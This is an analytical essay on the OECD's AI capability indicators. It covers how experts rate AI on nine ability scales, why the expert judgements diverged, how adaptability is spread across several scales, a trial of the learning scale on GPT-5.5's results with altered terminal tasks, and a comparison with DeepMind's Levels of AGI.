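| Ability | Level | Systems behind the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Language models such as GPT-4o |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o, and Sony's robot dog AIBO |
| Problem solving | 2 | Symbolic planning and checking programs |
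| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, Google's board-game program |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | The most advanced language models |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models and other generative AI |
| Vision | 3 | The best computer vision systems |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robot arms in factories |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots and industrial automation |

No single system has this profile. According to the OECD, language models alone would typically get a 2 for creativity. In problem solving, they can handle questions in everyday language, a level 3 ability, but the kinds of problem they can solve reliably are closer to level 1. The published rating of 2 for problem solving comes from older programs that are superhuman at narrow jobs such as planning deliveries.

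### How experts arrive at a level

Experts can base a rating on test results, competitions or studies of individual systems, and they use their own judgement where evidence is missing. Some abilities have much more evidence than others. For vision, three researchers sampled 120 applications from a database of more than 600, choosing ones that worked fairly robustly. Half were at level 2, three were at level 4 and none was at level 5. The researchers also gathered judgements on 32 component skills, such as detecting motion, from the literature, ChatGPT and a survey of computer scientists. Both the sample and the judgements suggested that level 3 was the highest at which any system performed robustly.

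The learning scale matters more for adaptability but has much weaker support. Its only listed author, Christian Lebiere, placed systems on the scale by analysing what kinds of information their designs allowed them to store, retrieve and learn. The OECD also describes measurements that researchers could develop, including how accurately a system generalises what it has learned. Until these measurements exist, the rating mostly reflects what a design should make possible, and a system whose design permits generalisation may still generalise badly.

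According to the OECD's overview of the ratings, a system must "consistently and reliably" show most aspects of a level's description to reach that level. The chapter on method has a stricter definition, in which AI at a given level can simulate all aspects of the ability up to that level, although an individual system may lack some. This difference affects the language rating. The experts put language models on the border between levels 2 and 3 because the models reasoned poorly, invented facts and could not learn as they went along. The models got a 3 because they met most of the other requirements, but they would have got a 2 under a strict reading of "all".

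### What went wrong with ratings alone

The OECD had previously relied much more on experts' judgement. In 2016 it asked 11 computer scientists whether current AI could answer each question in its Survey of Adult Skills, a test of everyday literacy and numeracy. It repeated the exercise in 2021 with 11 experts, six of them from the first group, and later added four specialists for numeracy. According to the OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?*, the share of literacy questions that most experts thought AI could answer rose from 55% to 80%. The share for numeracy fell by 14 percentage points, although nobody believed AI had become worse at mathematics.

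The experts had probably been rating different things. The instructions described one hypothetical system, which developers could spend up to a year and up to $1 million adapting to the test. Experts who imagined software trained on many similar questions rated it highly, while those who imagined a system that could reason about mathematics in any setting gave it low ratings. One expert's average for numeracy dropped from 70% to 2% because he assumed a more general system the second time. The overall fall also depended on who took part. Among the six experts who did both exercises, the share of questions at the third difficulty level that a majority thought AI could answer rose from 54% to 93%.

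In the 2021 literacy ratings, the experts' averages ranged from 46% to 100%, and at least two thirds of those with a definite opinion agreed on 48 of the 57 questions. In numeracy, they reached that level of agreement on only 18 of 56 questions. Five of the 15 experts had averages between 0% and 20%, and four had averages between 80% and 100%, so the majority vote was often decided by a small margin between two opposing groups.

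Much of the disagreement was about generalisation. The OECD reports that the experts thought it feasible to train separate systems on enough examples of each type of question, but that these systems would be "brittle" if the questions changed slightly. The experts disagreed about whether passing the test that way should count.

The OECD tried to fix the problem with clearer instructions. It gave the four numeracy specialists background on the test and nine sample questions, and asked them to describe a single system that could answer everything. Their ratings still ranged from very low to mostly positive, but the new instructions helped them agree in discussion that AI would probably be able to pass the test within a year. The lowest rater had judged the techniques available that day, while the others had allowed for the year of development specified in the instructions.

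The procedure for collecting judgements changed too. The 2016 group met for two days. Later groups used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer a survey separately, see a summary of everyone's answers, and can then revise their own. Baret, Révai and colleagues explain that the OECD added an online meeting because one expert might know of a system that the others didn't. In the meetings, experts often said how they would change their ratings, but none went back to the survey to change them. The averages therefore included ratings that some experts no longer held.

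The OECD also tried judging AI on tasks from real jobs. Kalamova, in *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests*, describes two pilot studies with 13 tasks from six occupations. One task was moving a paralysed patient, which requires several abilities at once in a setting that few computer scientists know. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* says that the second pilot asked for separate ratings of the abilities each task required. The OECD also explored direct test results as a more objective source, and the 2025 indicators combine these results with experts' judgement. The table of ratings gives one level for each ability but no figure for how far the experts agreed.

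### Adaptability without a scale of its own

None of the nine scales measures adaptability as such, but several include parts of it. The OECD's scale for knowledge, learning and memory comes closest:

| Level | What the system does | Example tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stores and retrieves structured information through exact queries | Accounting, managing schedules |
| 2 | Searches loosely organised information, but generalises poorly when data are missing | Online shopping, travel planning |
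| 3 | Learns meanings from massive datasets and generalises to novel situations, but cannot learn in real time | Writing stories, programming |
| 4 | Learns step by step by interacting with the world and other agents, and looks for gaps in its knowledge | Housework, supporting elderly people |
| 5 | Combines different kinds of knowledge, learning and memory to adapt in real time | Scientific research, arguing legal cases |

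The levels roughly follow the history of software, from databases to search engines to language models. These are different kinds of system, so the levels don't measure increasing amounts of a single ability such as generalisation.

Generalisation to novel situations appears at level 3, but the description has no threshold for how novel a situation must be. Both writing a story about an unusual pair of characters and learning a game with unknown rules might qualify. Level 4 is the first that clearly involves changing behaviour in response to experience. Its typical tasks take place in "unknown, uncertain or changing environments".

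Similar behaviour appears at different levels on the other scales. On the metacognition scale, an example of level 3 is a robot that meets an unfamiliar door handle and has to look for information or try different ways to open it. On the learning scale, learning how the handle works by trying it would be closer to level 4. On the robotic intelligence scale, coping with unknown types of object is at level 3, adjusting to a changing environment is at level 4, and generalising across a wide range of tasks is at level 5. On the problem-solving scale, learning from past experience is at level 4.

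An official who wants to know how adaptable AI was in 2024 would therefore find a 3 for learning and a 2 for each of the other three abilities. Averaging these ratings would not help, because the same behaviour would count towards more than one of them. The OECD acknowledges a similar inconsistency in its treatment of invented facts, a problem that AI should overcome at level 5 on two of the scales but that another scale links to level 3.

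### One system across two levels

The terminal tasks that researchers altered to break a model's assumptions provide enough detail to try the learning scale on GPT-5.5:

| Part of the description | Level | GPT-5.5's results |
|---|---|---|
| Can do programming and similar work | 3 | Completed 97.0% of attempts at the original tasks |
| Generalises to novel situations | 3 | Completed 74.5% of attempts at the changed tasks |
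| Notices gaps in its knowledge | 4 | Recognised the change as unexpected in about 80% of attempts |
| Learns by interacting with the world | 4 | Found a working alternative in 77.5% of attempts |
| Builds on what it learned earlier | 4 | Not measured, because each attempt counted separately |

GPT-5.5 does much of what level 4 describes but fails a quarter of the time at one part of level 3. Its rating depends on how often it must succeed to count as doing something "consistently", and the OECD's rule sets no percentage. If 70% is enough, GPT-5.5 meets both parts of level 3 and two of the three parts of level 4, so it gets a 4. If 90% is required, it meets only one of the two parts of level 3, which is not "most", so it gets a 2. A rater looking for a compromise would choose 3, the level that language models already had in 2024.

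The single number also hides differences between systems. Mistral-Large-3 failed most of its attempts at the changed tasks, but it too is a language model that writes programs, so a rater going by its design would give it a 3. The OECD's own ratings are a clearer example. GPT-4o and AIBO both got a 2 for social interaction, although GPT-4o has a strong social memory and no body, while AIBO has a body and much more basic problem-solving skills. These ratings would be of little help to someone choosing a companion for a lonely relative.

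### Progress since the ratings

The OECD planned its first update to the indicators for the beginning of 2026. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* said the update would rate reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek's R1. In June 2026, however, the project's page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, still showed no revised ratings.

*The OECD AI exposure measure*, published in May 2026, uses the indicators to compare AI's capabilities with the requirements of different occupations. It finds that AI is closest to meeting the requirements of routine office work and furthest from meeting those of jobs that involve complex decisions and responsibility. It doesn't treat a close match as a forecast, because the effects also depend on adoption, regulation and social choices. If the comparison still uses the 2024 levels, it understates how close AI has come to meeting the requirements of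 some of these occupations.

In 2024 the experts knew of no agent that could learn step by step from the world or recognise gaps in its own knowledge, as level 4 of the learning scale requires. GPT-6 Astra has since learned dozens of games without instructions, and coding agents have found new methods when their first ones failed in obscure programming languages. These results are good evidence for part of level 4 but weaker evidence for the whole level, because the games and programming problems were small, gave quick feedback and took place entirely on a computer, unlike a task such as looking after an elderly person in an unfamiliar flat.

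The level 2 rating for robotic intelligence was questionable even in 2024. The OECD gives high-performance driving "in diverse and dynamic environments" as an example of level 5, and Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles without a human driver by the end of that year. The OECD's explanation mentions delivery robots and industrial automation but not robotaxis. Waymo could arguably be rated below level 5, because its cars do only one job and sometimes request information from people. Even so, a system that performs a level-5 task on public roads every day is hard to reconcile with the claim that the most advanced robots are at level 2.

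### The case for a short description

The OECD compares its indicators to figures such as economic growth, inflation and unemployment, which simplify a complicated situation so that non-experts can follow it over time. Benchmark scores help them much less. *From PISA to AI* asks what o1's score of 0.893 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, means to an official who wants to know whether AI can manage a rowdy class or tile a roof.

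Human abilities also change slowly, so a description of them should stay useful for longer than a benchmark. This argument is strong because the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% to 91% in a year, while "learns from interaction in changing environments" still means what it did in 2024. The scales also cover abilities, such as social interaction, that have few good tests. Leaving these out until tests exist would show policy makers only the abilities that are easy to measure.

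But a stable scale needs frequent ratings, and the OECD's ratings have become dated even though its level descriptions have not. The position of the levels is also partly a choice. The OECD says that all its ratings are 2 or 3 as an indirect result of how it built the scales, which put the steps AI has achieved at the bottom and the remaining steps at the top. If the experts had divided the remaining steps into three levels instead of two, the same systems would have been lower on the scale. The claim in *From PISA to AI* that AI is "still well behind humans across all scales" therefore depends much more on the descriptions of what AI could not do than on the numbers.

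Level 5 also means different things on different scales, because some compare AI with average people and others with experts. The OECD wants to fix this, among other things, and expects many researchers to disagree with its judgements. It also planned to survey an expert panel monthly from 2026, and to work from 2027 on new tests for levels that lack them. Tests would help most at level 4 of the learning scale, where agents are now producing evidence that analysing their design cannot supply.

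Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2024) instead defines its upper levels by the share of skilled adults that a system outperforms. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" one reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. The scheme rates narrow and general systems separately. The OECD objects that such definitions are abstract and hard to measure in practice, which is true unless someone has chosen the tasks and the people to compare the system with.

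Once they have, though, a percentile is much more definite than "most aspects" of a paragraph. The ARC Prize Foundation's records of ten people playing each public game would show roughly where a system ranks among them, and nobody would have to decide what "consistently" means. But ten players are too few to identify a 99th percentile, and an official couldn't learn from a rank among them which jobs the system could do, which the OECD's descriptions are mainly meant to show.
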